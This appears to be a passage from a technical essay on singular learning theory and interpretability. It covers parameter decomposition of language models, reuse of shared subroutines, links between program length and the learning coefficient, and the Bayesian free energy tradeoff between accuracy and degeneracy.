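A network far below that limit may still have little freedom. In the rotation test, noise was already a problem with 500 circuits of 16 weights each. That is 8,000 numbers per layer, less than 1% of the million weights in the large matrix. Changing weights that no circuit needs can also carry noise into active circuits, so even those weights are not necessarily free.

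### Looking for modules in the weights

If modules share neurons and attention heads, they may be easier to find in parameter space. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which treats all of a network's parameters as one long vector and splits it into component vectors. The components should add up to the original parameters, each should be as simple as possible, and any one input should need as few of them as possible. Two components can be separate even if they overlap in the same weights.

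The method proved expensive and fragile. Every component is as large as the whole network, the user has to choose in advance how many are active on an input, and the gradients that estimate each component's importance can be misleading. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the large components with rank-one pieces of individual weight matrices:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

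Each piece, or subcomponent, reads one direction of a layer's input and writes one direction of its output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, which allows for superposition. A small trained network assigns each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and checks that the original network's output stays the same, while a penalty pushes g towards zero. Testing many partial removals matters because two subcomponents might cancel each other, in which case removing both would leave the output unchanged but removing only one would change it.

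If a subcomponent has g = 0 on some input, it can shrink by any amount without affecting the output, so shrinking it is a free direction for that input. But a free direction of the behavioural loss has to be free on every training input. The method therefore finds parts that are unused on many inputs, and these need not add to the network's overall degeneracy.

Stochastic decomposition recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models, including the toy model of superposition and networks whose circuits span more than one layer. One test case, a network that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, is weaker evidence than it first seemed. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the network's advantage to an unintended mixing of inputs in the training labels, and the advantage vanished without the mixing. Christensen and Smith (2025)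 adapted the method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model that continues repeated sequences, and found subcomponents of GPT-2-small that correspond to concepts such as golf and basketball.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, April 2026) gave the first decomposition of a full language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embeddings. It used a new version of the method that also searches for the partial removals that do the most damage. Of the 38,912 subcomponents across 24 weight matrices, 9,972 were in use, and an average of 205 of these (2.1%) mattered at each position in the text. If subcomponents were independent and equally frequent, a given pair would matter together at about one position in 2,400. Many attention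 subcomponents spanned several heads, so a search that treated each head as a unit would have missed them.

The reconstruction is incomplete. The original model's loss was 2.71, and the subcomponents together gave 2.72. With only the subcomponents of non-zero importance switched on, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A 20-step search for damaging removals found ones that shifted the outputs by a KL divergence of 0.83, and a 160-step search found ones that shifted them by 25. The developers argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but the 160-step result means that subcomponents with low importance scores can still matter a great deal in some combinations.

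The number of subcomponents is also evidence about packing. Each of the 24 matrices has rank at most 768, for a total of 18,432, and the decomposition uses only about half that many subcomponents (9,972). This agrees with Bushnaq's impression of GPT-2 Small, but it does not prove that the model has spare parameters. Each subcomponent takes at least 1,535 numbers to specify, so all of them need more than 15 million, which is over half the number of parameters that the method decomposed.

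Some kinds of circuit remain difficult to separate. *Ping pong computation in superposition* gives a noise-free construction that runs one circuit at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues say that it fits 64 circuits into layers of width 21, and that the weights of eight circuits can add up to a single rank-one matrix. Counting active subcomponents gives no reason to split such a matrix, so the 2026 method also penalizes subcomponents that are active too often. One of the developers says, in the comments on the online announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, that the method would struggle to separate several circuits in the same layer that are all active at every position. It could not separate circuits that are always active at the same times.

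### Which parts the argument needs

Superposition undermines the version of the weak-coupling argument in which modules are groups of neurons, but it does not refute the argument itself. A network's neurons can look entangled even when its circuits rarely affect one another, so finding no clusters of neurons is only weak evidence against modularity. The components found by parameter decomposition are more plausible modules, and because they are rarely active together, there is reason to expect little interference between them at moderate resolution.

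The proof for separate modules does not carry over to overlapping components, because it requires each module to have its own parameters. The bound on the Hessian's rank shows that sharing weights need not reduce the freedom in the parameters, but it does not show that weak interaction between components increases it. The decompositions are also not independent evidence that networks consist of rarely used parts, because the objective used to train them rewards such parts. The evidence is how well the parts reproduce the network, which so far they do only partly.

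In a network near capacity, the argument is weaker still, because there is little freedom for weak coupling to preserve.

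## Reuse of shared subroutines

The argument from weak coupling concerns freedom that modules already have, but a network may also gain freedom by needing fewer parameters. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2022), argues in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* that the fewer parameters a behaviour needs, the more are free to vary, so the behaviour fills more of parameter space and training is more likely to find it. He makes this argument in support of learned search, but it applies to any routine. Training should therefore be more likely to find a network that learns one routine for several tasks than one that learns a copy for each.

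Reuse means using one piece of learned computation for several kinds of input or task, and it differs from modularity. A network could have one module for reading digits and another for reading letters that share nothing, each with its own edge detectors. Another network could have a single set of edge detectors that feeds every later unit, which is reuse without modularity. Sharing can make a network less modular because every task that uses the shared computation needs a connection to it, and Bushnaq and colleagues count such connections as a drawback.

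### When sharing pays

Suppose k tasks need the same subroutine, and each separate copy adds λ_g to the learning coefficient. If the copies have their own weights and outputs, their coefficients add up to kλ_g. A single shared copy adds λ_g once, plus a cost R for the extra routing that brings each task's inputs to the subroutine and returns the results. Sharing gives the lower total only if

(k − 1)λ_g > R

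Suppose the subroutine is a layer of 20 hidden units, each with 10 incoming and 5 outgoing weights, and routing takes 125 effective parameters per task. Rescaling gives each unit one free direction, so a unit has 14 effective parameters and the subroutine has 280 (λ_g = 140). For five tasks, separate copies take 1,400 effective parameters, while sharing takes 280 + 625 = 905. For two tasks, the totals are 560 and 530, so sharing saves only 30.

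The inequality assumes that every task needs the full subroutine. If each of the five tasks could use a specialised version with 100 effective parameters, separate versions would take only 500 in total, fewer than sharing the full subroutine. The inequality also requires λ_g to be what a copy adds to a task's other weights. In the earlier example of two circuits that share a weight s, each circuit's remaining weight could do what s does, so a separate copy of s would add nothing and sharing saved nothing.

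For realistic subroutines, neither side of the inequality is easy to calculate, because so few learning coefficients are known exactly.

### What an idle unit costs

The comparison so far treats the parameters saved by sharing as completely free. But if both solutions belong to the same network, the units that would have held the other copies are still there, and their weights have to stay at values that don't disturb the output.

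Consider a hidden unit with incoming weights a₁, …, a_d and outgoing weights w₁, …, w_m. It computes a·x from its inputs x and sends the result to m other units. If the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1, the average squared size of the unit's contribution is

L = |a|²|w|²

The factor |a|² is a sum of d squares and |w|² is a sum of m squares, so their coefficients are d/2 and m/2. The product rule from the section on weak coupling then gives λ = min(m, d)/2. The unit is idle if all its incoming weights or all its outgoing weights are zero, and the case that requires fewer zero weights determines how fast the volume shrinks.

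In the example, an idle unit therefore counts as 5 effective parameters, compared with 14 for a used one. Sharing saves 9 effective parameters per unit instead of 14. If λ₀ is the total cost of the idle units left by one missing copy, the condition becomes

(k − 1)(λ_g − λ₀) > R

| Tasks | Routing cost | Saving if idle units are free | Saving if each idle unit costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 280 | 180 |
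| 3 | 375 | 560 | 360 |
| 4 | 500 | 840 | 540 |
| 5 | 625 | 1,120 | 720 |

All entries are effective parameter counts. Sharing lowers the count for two or more tasks if idle units add nothing to it, but only for four or more if each idle unit adds 5.

The formula min(m, d)/2 assumes that the inputs vary in all d directions, that all m receiving units affect the output, that the idle unit has no bias, and that its response is proportional to its incoming weights when these are small. It also holds the rest of the network fixed, and so can greatly overstate how much the unit adds to the learning coefficient.

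Two-layer linear networks show how large this last effect can be. For a rank-9 function with ten inputs and ten outputs, Aoyagi's exact results give an effective parameter count of 99 with nine hidden units and 100 with ten. The tenth, idle unit adds only 1, instead of the 10 that the simple formula gives, because the used units can compensate for most changes in its weights.

This doesn't necessarily help the case for reuse, because leaving one unit idle doesn't lower the count in this network. The count is still 100 if the tenth unit is also used, so that the function has rank 10.

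ReLU networks with biases can have idle units that add no effective parameters. If the inputs are bounded, a sufficiently negative bias keeps a unit switched off for every input, and its weights can then vary within limits without any effect. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, prove an upper bound on the free energy that reflects this. Suppose the smallest network that fits the data has 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and 2 outputs, which gives 67 parameters with biases. For inputs that are bounded or never negative, the bound corresponds to 67 effective parameters, however many hidden units we add. For other inputs, each surplus unit in the first hidden layer can add up to 2 effective parameters, one for each output it feeds. Surplus units in deeper layers add none in either case, because their inputs are never negative,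 so negative weights can keep them off.

Even a unit that adds nothing to λ reduces the constant c in the volume law, because only some settings of its weights keep it off. If one setting in a thousand keeps a unit off, the 80 units left idle when five tasks share a routine reduce the volume by a factor of 10²⁴⁰. Using those units would reduce it far more, by a factor of about 10²²⁴⁰ at ε = 10⁻⁴, ignoring constants, because they would add 1,120 effective parameters.

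### Why a network may need several copies

In a feedforward network, signals pass through each layer only once. A routine stored in the third layer cannot process a result that the fifth layer produces, so the network needs another copy in a later layer. If k tasks need the routine at p different depths, the network needs at least p copies, and sharing can save at most (k − p)λ_g. A recurrent network can run the same weights again on its own results, and so can a language model that writes out its reasoning, because each word it writes becomes new input.

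Questions that combine two facts provide a test. To answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", a model has to look up Bob's mother and then look up her boss. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, compare three ways of storing what such questions require. With 1,000 people and 17 relations, naming a person takes about 10 bits, and the three methods need very different amounts of storage:

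| Method | Stored answers | Approximate size in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One table of facts, used twice | 17,000 | 170,000 |
| Two copies of the table, at different depths | 34,000 | 340,000 |
| Every two-step answer memorised separately | 289,000 | 2.9 million |

Johnston and colleagues trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on fictional profiles and compared how much the models learned with an earlier estimate that a transformer can store about 2 bits per parameter. When the models answered two-step questions directly, the results fitted best with their having learned each fact twice. When the models wrote out the intermediate person first, the results suggested that they had learned each fact only once. As expected if they needed two copies, models answering directly could not use a fact as the second step if they had seen it only in one-step questions. Johnston and colleagues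 do not consider the capacity results conclusive, because these depend on both the 2-bit estimate and the proposed method. They also could not find the intermediate answers by probing the models' activations.

Having copies in the right order isn't enough either. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) forced a model to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second, but the model still failed to combine invented facts without writing out the intermediate step.

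Recurrence makes reuse possible but does not guarantee it. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, compared an ordinary eight-layer transformer with a looped one that runs the same four layers twice. Both learned 10,000 single facts about two separate groups of entities, but two-step questions about only one group. Neither model ever correctly answered more than 1.2% of the two-step questions about the other group, although the looped model had all the weights it needed for a second lookup.

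Zhang and Chen attribute the looped model's failure to the form in which the intermediate result reaches the second pass. The model learned to look up facts from an entity's embedding, the list of numbers that represents its name in the input, but the second pass receives the entity as part of a hidden state. They therefore built looped models called Baton that convert the intermediate result back into an embedding. When trained only to predict answers, two of the three variants reached 98 to 100% on the same questions. The conversion is part of the routing cost in the inequality, and here Zhang and Chen built it into the architecture. They add that an ordinary looped model can also succeed if its training data contain many more two-step examples per fact.

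Reuse was less stable when the model was trained on every word, as language models normally are. The best Baton variant trained this way reached an average peak accuracy of 78% over six runs, but accuracy then fell and ended between 14% and 86%. During the decline the model still recalled both facts but failed at the second step, so a network can learn to reuse a routine and later lose the ability.

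### The distillation objection

Ivan Vendrov had argued in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) that training does not favour compact programs as strongly as people assume. In the comments on johnswentworth's post, he objected to the argument from volume. If training favours solutions that leave many parameters free, he would have expected that a model like GPT-3 could be distilled, meaning that a model 10 to 100 times smaller could be trained to imitate it. He wrote that in practice people could shrink models by perhaps a factor of two before performance dropped dramatically, so most of the parameters seemed essential.

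Lucius Bushnaq replied that a factor of two would already be a lot. If half of a network's N directions are free, λ is N/4 instead of N/2. With only 1,000 parameters and ε = 10⁻⁴, this makes the low-loss volume about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times larger, again leaving out constants. So a strong bias toward degenerate solutions is compatible with modest distillation.

He also doubted that free directions always line up with individual parameters. If they do not, p free directions would not let us discard p parameters. This objection applies most obviously to pruning, which deletes parts of an existing network, but the two-layer linear network shows that it can also apply to distillation, which trains a new one. With ten inputs, ten hidden units, ten outputs and full rank, the network has 200 weights and an effective parameter count of 100. Half its directions are free, yet no two-layer network with fewer hidden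 units can compute the same function, because a narrower layer would lower the rank. Reducing the number of weights requires changing the architecture to a single layer.

In 2026 experiments by Matveev and colleagues, deletion methods missed much of the redundancy in wide networks, which supports this distinction between free directions and removable parameters. Urdshals and colleagues measure compression in bits. For a model with d parameters and n data points, the leading term in the description length is (d/2) log n if the model has no degeneracy and λ log n if it is degenerate. A degenerate model can be much more compressible than its parameter count suggests, but the compression may come from storing the weights less precisely, without making the network smaller.

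Memorised facts also limit distillation. Johnston and colleagues found that models trained on one-step questions stored about 1.6 bits per parameter. A model close to this limit cannot shrink much without losing facts, even if it uses one compact lookup routine for every question. We therefore cannot infer much about reuse from Vendrov's factor of two unless we know how much of the model stores unrelated facts. A much larger factor would weaken his objection, but only if the small model kept the large model's full range of behaviour, not just its results on a few tests.

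Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, argued that simpler behaviours fill more of parameter space. Vendrov replied with the example of a model that is a single N × N matrix. A behaviour that corresponds to a non-invertible matrix may take up more volume than any one behaviour that corresponds to an invertible matrix, but a random matrix is almost certainly invertible. Similarly, networks with separate copies could outnumber those with a shared routine, and mixed solutions may outnumber modular ones.

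### Shared components in language models

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the circuits that GPT-2 Medium uses for two tasks. In one, the model reads about two people, sees one of the names again, and has to supply the other. In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them. Of the 32 attention heads that mattered most, the two tasks shared 25, or 78%. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy a word into the answer. The circuits differ mainly between these two steps, where three heads signal which name to avoid in the name task and three other heads signal which object to look for in the colour task.

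The heads that signal what to avoid in the name task were also active in the colour task, but their signal was too noisy to help. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the name task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The copying heads also responded as expected from the name circuit. This is stronger evidence of reuse than the overlap, because it suggests that the two tasks share a mechanism as well as the same heads.

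Overlap between circuits is weaker evidence of reuse on its own. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks in five language models. When they described circuits as sets of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, even unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions overlapped heavily. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than disabling another task's circuit. When they described circuits as sets of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points, and circuits for different tasks had almost no neurons in common. A second method of finding circuits gave differences of 5.4 points for heads and blocks and 26.8 points for neurons.

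In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. Such a block is reused if it does something that every task needs, but it may instead hold unrelated computations in superposition. The neuron results don't rule out reuse, because a shared routine spread over changing sets of neurons would be hard to find in them. Neuron circuits varied greatly even within a task, and neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example.

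In *How Can Knowledge of a Task’s Modular Structure Improve Generalization*, Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis (2025) compared dense networks with modular ones on tasks whose structure they knew, varying how much of that structure they built into the architecture. Networks that reused modules learned more efficiently and generalised better, especially when data were scarce. This shows that reuse helps when a designer knows where to put it, but not that an ordinary network would learn to reuse modules or that the shared solution has a lower λ.

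### Learning coefficients for parts of a network

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced a measurement that connects individual components to λ. They choose a set of weights V, such as one attention head, and keep all other weights fixed. They also choose a kind of data q′, such as computer code. If vol(t) is the volume of settings of V whose loss on q′ differs from the trained network's by less than t, the refined coefficient is

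λ(V, q′) = −lim log₂ [vol(t/2) / vol(t)] as t → 0

Restricting the weights gives a weight-refined coefficient, and changing the data gives a data-refined one.

In a small language model with two attention layers, heads that followed simple general rules had lower weight-refined coefficients than heads that memorised many common word sequences. The heads with low coefficients included induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. This single rule applies to any repeated text. The result agrees with the idea that a general routine is less complex than a store of special cases, but the heads did different jobs, so the comparison is not between two solutions to one task.

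The model had two induction heads in its second layer. Their coefficients were almost identical on the general training text, but on code one head had a clearly higher coefficient. Wang and colleagues disabled each head and found that the one with the higher coefficient on code mattered more for patterns with punctuation and special characters. The model had therefore learned two partly specialised versions of a similar routine. Because both heads were in the same layer, the need for copies at different depths cannot explain the duplication.

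Refined coefficients could also help distinguish a shared routine from unrelated computations in the same component. Suppose the loss is quadratic and a head has 40 effective parameters on task A and 40 on task B. On a mixture of the two tasks, the head has 40 if both constrain the same combinations of weights and 80 if they constrain entirely different ones. A total near 80 would be evidence against a shared routine even if both tasks depend on the head, but matching constraints would not prove that the tasks use the same algorithm.

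This test would need more reliable estimates than are available for large models. The test compares a value with a sum, but Wang and colleagues trust the ordering of their estimates more than the values. The test should also use the behavioural loss, because the trained weights may not be at a minimum of the ordinary loss on a chosen kind of data.

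## Program length and the learning coefficient

A program that calls one subroutine five times is usually shorter than one that contains five copies of it. People often argue for reuse on this ground, adding that shorter programs fill more of parameter space. The description length of a function is the number of bits in a program that computes it. Its Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest such program on a fixed universal machine, one that can run any program.

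The claim about space is correct for programs written in bits. Suppose a machine reads strings of exactly N bits and ignores whatever follows the end of a shorter program. Any of 2^(N−K) endings can then follow a K-bit program without changing what it computes, so at least a fraction 2^(−K) of all the strings compute the same thing. Shortening the program by ten bits makes this fraction 1,024 times larger. Solomonoff induction, an idealised and uncomputable prediction method that averages over all programs, favours short programs in this way.

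Network parameters need not behave like this. In the single linear layer from the section on weak coupling, λ is d²/2 for every weight matrix. With d = 100, λ is 5,000 both for the identity matrix, which a line of code can describe, and for a random matrix with 8-bit entries, which takes about 80,000 bits to describe. Any link between program length and λ therefore has to come from the architecture.

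### The cost of writing a predictor into the weights

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, bounds the error of a Bayesian learner by the cost of specifying a good predictor in its parameter space. The learner starts with a uniform prior over a region of volume V₀ and predicts binary labels. Choose any parameter setting w* and any tolerance ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings whose log-probabilities stay within ε bits of those of w* on every possible input. After n examples,

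learner's total error ≤ total error of w* + nε + log₂(V₀/V(ε))

The last term is the number of bits needed to locate w* to the chosen precision. The proof discards every setting outside the region around w*. The remaining settings hold a share V(ε)/V₀ of the prior, and each predicts any label at most ε bits worse than w* does. Discarding the others can only lower the probability the learner assigns to the data, so the result is an upper bound on its error.

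A coin with an unknown chance of heads shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose the prior is uniform between 0 and 1, the coin is fair, and we toss it 1,000 times. The bound is tightest at a tolerance of about 0.0014 bits, where it limits the learner's error to 11.4 bits more than that of someone who knows the coin is fair. The actual average excess is about 4 bits. The gap exists because a label's log-probability changes in proportion to the error in the parameter, while the average loss changes with the square of that error. V(ε) therefore shrinks like ε here, not like ε^(1/2).

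In return, the bound holds even if the inputs are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. It still holds if the inputs change after training, a case that the standard results of singular learning theory do not cover.

Bushnaq proves a similar bound for a learner that averages over programs with limited length, running time and memory. The learner's error is at most that of any program within the limits, plus that program's length. Extending this result to networks requires showing that a short program can be specified in the weights with few bits, and the argument for reuse needs the same step. *From SLT to AIT* conjectures, but does not prove, that the number of bits needed is at most the program's length plus a fixed number for writing a universal machine into the weights.

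Bushnaq thinks the conjecture is probably false for arbitrary architectures. For example, a family of polynomials meets his definition of a network, but he doubts it behaves much like a space of programs. Recurrent networks and transformers that write out their reasoning can simulate a universal machine within limits, but he could not prove the conjecture for the transformers either. He finds the converse more plausible, because a program with enough time and memory can simulate a network.

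### From a low λ to a short code

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove a link from λ to code length. They build a single program that imitates any given computable Bayesian model, provided the model meets certain smoothness conditions. The program uses random bits to choose a cell of parameter space and generates data from the parameters at the cell's centre. As it produces more data, it moves to smaller cells inside the first one, which keeps the error at step t to at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, so the probability the program assigns to any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's.

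Solomonoff's average includes this program. For n independent draws from the true distribution, its code length is therefore at most

nLₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

where Lₙ is the average loss of the best parameters on the data. The bounded term includes the cost of describing the model. A low λ thus guarantees a short code for the data. The theorem does not say that data with a short code have a low λ in a given model, and the linear layer shows that they need not.

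*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves a link in both directions, but for the size of the weights instead of λ. The result covers looped transformers whose weights are multiples of a fixed step δ. For a function of complexity K, the smallest possible value of Σ|w|^p/δ^p approaches K/log₂ K as K grows. At a million bits, that is about 50,000. This sum is at least the number of non-zero weights, so a small value requires most weights to be zero. However, a zero weight is not necessarily free to vary, as in the copying layer.

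Musat's link also concerns only the single best setting of the weights. Preliminary analysis in the same paper suggests that the full posterior under common priors, such as a Gaussian, does not match Solomonoff's. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) shows that training objectives for transformers can have optimality guarantees like those of Kolmogorov complexity. But these objectives have to be chosen, and the fact that they exist does not show that ordinary parameter volume follows program length.

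### Turing machines with read errors

In *Programs as Singularities* (2025), Murfet and Troiani apply λ directly to programs. A Turing machine follows a table that specifies, for each state and symbol, what to write, which state to enter and how to move. Following *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021), they replace each entry with a probability distribution over possible entries. A simulator runs the machine for a fixed number of steps and draws a fresh sample each time it reads an entry. Ordinary programs are then the corners of a continuous parameter space, and λ describes how the loss grows as read errors become possible.

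Let g_i(x) be the number of places where a single read error of type i would flip the answer on input x. Murfet and Troiani prove that, for a polynomial with the same λ as the loss, the second derivative for error types i and j is twice the average of g_i(x)g_j(x). As with the behavioural loss of a neural network, each entry of the Hessian measures how much two kinds of change affect the same inputs. If a program handles two groups of inputs in separate branches, the entries that pair an error in one branch with an error in the other are zero, because an error in one branch cannot affect inputs that the other handles.

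The worked example is a machine that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. The machine runs for two steps on each of the six strings of length one or two. There are 30 types of read error, and 24 of them cannot flip any answer on their own. The effects of the other six are linearly dependent, so the Hessian has rank 4. But moving along the two extra flat directions would require negative error probabilities, so all six types count within the actual parameter space.

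Murfet and Troiani also prove that if only d types of error can occur, and the program still gives the right answer after any C errors, then λ ≤ d/(2(C + 1)). For the 24 harmless types, d = 24 and C = 1, so the bound is 6. The other six types add 1/2 each, so λ for all 30 types lies between 3 and 9. It would be 15 if every error mattered on its own.

The same reasoning shows that a longer program can have a lower λ. Suppose a program has 200 types of read error, each of which can flip an answer, so λ = 100. Suppose a longer program runs the same code three times and takes a majority vote, which introduces 40 new types of error. If the vote corrects any single error in the original code, each of the 200 original types adds at most 1/4 to λ and each new type adds at most 1/2, so λ is at most 70. This comparison holds the rest of the table fixed, and a real voting procedure might be hard to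 protect from errors that disrupt its control flow.

These results also depend on the simulator. Murfet and Troiani describe one that uses a built-in lookup table to skip part of a program's work, so errors in the skipped part have no effect. Switching universal machines changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but Murfet and Troiani know of no similar guarantee for the geometry. Their learner averages over noisy Turing machines, so the values of λ do not transfer to neural networks.

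### Compressing language models

The theorem of Urdshals and colleagues uses a code that gives a model a length of log(V_total/V(ε)), so by construction a model that fills more of parameter space has a shorter description. The λ log n term from the previous section follows if the data are independent and come from a distribution that the architecture can express. The code describes a model relative to an architecture that sender and receiver already share, so the description need not resemble the shortest program for the function.

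A less formal argument gives the number of bits needed for each of a network's d weights at a loss tolerance of ε:

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

Urdshals and colleagues tested the trend on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from 2,000 to 90,000 training steps. They rounded the weights to an evenly spaced grid and looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. This experiment produced the nearly linear relation described in the first section.

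Other kinds of compression gave less regular results. When weight matrices were replaced with products of smaller ones, checkpoints with higher estimates of λ mostly tolerated less compression, but the trend levelled off late in training for the largest model. Checkpoints with higher estimates also mostly tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. Noise of a fixed size gave a more complicated pattern, and the results of removing attention heads were too irregular to compare with λ.

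The estimates of λ were only in the hundreds. For λ = 500, 6.9 billion weights and ε = 0.5, the formula gives about 7 × 10⁻⁸ bits per weight, whereas the coarsest grid their method allows takes 2 bits per weight. The experiment supports the predicted trend but not the predicted amount of compression. Even the trend may partly reflect training time, since both the estimates and the required precision rose during training. The checkpoints also compute different functions, so comparing them cannot show whether a shorter program for the same function has a lower λ.

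### A recursive procedure and a lookup table

Program length does not measure running time. A program of a few hundred bits can run for a million steps, and a feedforward network would need a separate copy of the routine for each step. Musat's result therefore relies on looping. For residual networks, which have a fixed number of layers, Musat cites a 2025 proof by Jacot that relates the size of the weights to the size of the smallest binary circuit. A circuit also needs separate parts for successive steps, so its size can far exceed the length of the shortest program.

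A recursive program can decide whether a string of k bits contains an odd number of ones by combining the first bit with the answer for the remaining bits using XOR, which returns 1 if two bits differ. A lookup table for the same task stores all 2^k answers. Suppose the recursive program takes 100 bits and the table takes one bit per answer.

An XOR block in a network receives only four possible pairs of bits. Apart from exceptional points, it therefore has at most four effective parameters, because any parameter change that preserves the four outputs leaves the network's function unchanged. A looped network can use one block for the whole k-bit string, while a feedforward chain needs k − 1 blocks. A network that stores each answer in its own weight has 2^k effective parameters.

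| Input bits | Recursive program (bits) | Table (bits) | Looped network | Feedforward chain | Lookup network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 100 | 64 | 4 | 20 | 64 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | 4 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 100 | 1,048,576 | 4 | 76 | 1,048,576 |

The last three columns give effective parameter counts, excluding idle units. The counts for the looped network and the chain are upper bounds. For strings of up to six bits, the table is the shorter program, but the looped network has the lower λ. The two measures rank them differently because the looped network's architecture already contains the loop, which the recursive program has to specify.

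The chain does well here because the task takes few steps. Suppose the task is instead to apply a fixed rule to a 10-bit number 5,000 times and report one bit of the result. The recursive program is still short, and a looped network still stores the rule once. A feedforward network with 50 layers cannot apply the rule 5,000 times in succession, so unless there is a shortcut, it has to store the 1,024 answers.

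Even a network deep enough for all 5,000 copies might not have a lower λ than the table. There are only 1,024 outputs to constrain, so apart from exceptional points, no solution has more than 1,024 effective parameters. If each copy of the rule has 40, adding them up gives a bound of 200,000. This is far above 1,024, so it doesn't show that the network has any advantage over the table.

Inputs outside the original domain can change which program gives the lower bound. In the example of strings of ones and zeros, suppose that writing the three-bit table into a looped network's weights takes 40 bits and writing the recursive procedure takes 60. If we ignore the tolerance term, the table gives the lower version of Bushnaq's bound while all the strings have three bits. On longer strings, a network using the table can only guess, which adds one bit per string to the table's bound. The two bounds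 are equal after 20 longer strings, and after that the recursive procedure gives the lower one.

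## Accuracy against degeneracy in the Bayesian free energy

Sharing one routine between tasks can lower λ and still make a network's predictions worse, because a shared routine may suit each task less well than a specialised one. A Bayesian learner weighs the two effects through the free energy, the negative logarithm of a region's posterior weight. For a solution with average training loss L and n examples,

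F ≈ nL + λ log n

A lower F means more posterior weight, and each reduction of 1 multiplies the weight by e, about 2.7. Logarithms here are natural.

### Where the two terms come from

With a uniform prior, the weight of a region is the integral of e^(−nL(w)) over its parameters. The region's lowest loss, L, contributes a common factor of e^(−nL), which becomes nL when we take the negative logarithm. The remaining integrand is close to 1 where the loss exceeds L by much less than 1/n and close to 0 where it exceeds L by much more, so its integral is roughly V(1/n), the volume of parameters whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum. By the volume law this is about c n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log n − log c. A multiplicity m above 1 adds a smaller term, −(m − 1) log log n.

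For a single parameter with loss ½hw², the integral equals √(2π/(nh)), as long as the prior extends well beyond the low-loss interval. Its negative logarithm is ½ log n + ½ log(h/2π). The first term is λ log n with λ = 1/2, and the second does not depend on n. At n = 10⁶ the first term is 6.9. With a curvature h of 0.01, the second term reduces the total to 3.7, so the constants that the short formula omits can be large.

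*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) derives the quadratic case in the same way and then states Watanabe's general theorem, which also covers prediction. If the model can represent the true distribution, a Bayesian learner's expected extra loss on the next example is about λ/n. Adding these losses over n examples gives λ log n again, so the second term is the total extra loss from having to learn the parameters. Over a million examples, half of that extra loss comes from the first thousand.

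Going from a million examples to a billion multiplies the loss term by 1,000 but log n by only 1.5. Any fixed difference in loss therefore eventually outweighs any fixed difference in λ.

### Three comparisons

If a general solution has lower loss and lower λ than a specialised one, both terms of the free energy favour the general solution at every n.

Second, the general solution may be more accurate but less degenerate. If specialised heuristics fail on one input in a thousand, and each failure adds 1 unit of loss, the general solution's average loss is lower by 0.001. If its λ is higher by 50, the two effects balance when 0.001n = 50 log n, at about 670,000 examples.

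| Examples | Gain from lower loss | Cost of higher λ | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 461 | Specialised, by 451 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 576 | Specialised, by 476 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 691 | General, by 309 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 806 | General, by 9,194 |

At a million examples, a lead of 309 corresponds to odds of about 10¹³⁴ to 1. The switch is also abrupt. The odds go from 150 to 1 against the general solution to 150 to 1 for it over about 11,000 examples, which is less than 2% of the data needed to reach the crossover.

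In the third case, the general solution has lower λ but slightly higher loss. This can happen when the training tasks come from a fixed set that a network can memorise. If the general solution's λ is lower by 200 and its loss higher by 0.0001, it is more likely than the specialised solution up to about 35 million examples, and less likely beyond that.

These crossovers are rough estimates, because the constants can change them a lot. In the second case, suppose the extra λ of 50 comes from 100 quadratic parameters, each with curvature 0.01 and a uniform prior over an interval of length 1. The crossover then falls from 670,000 examples to about 310,000.

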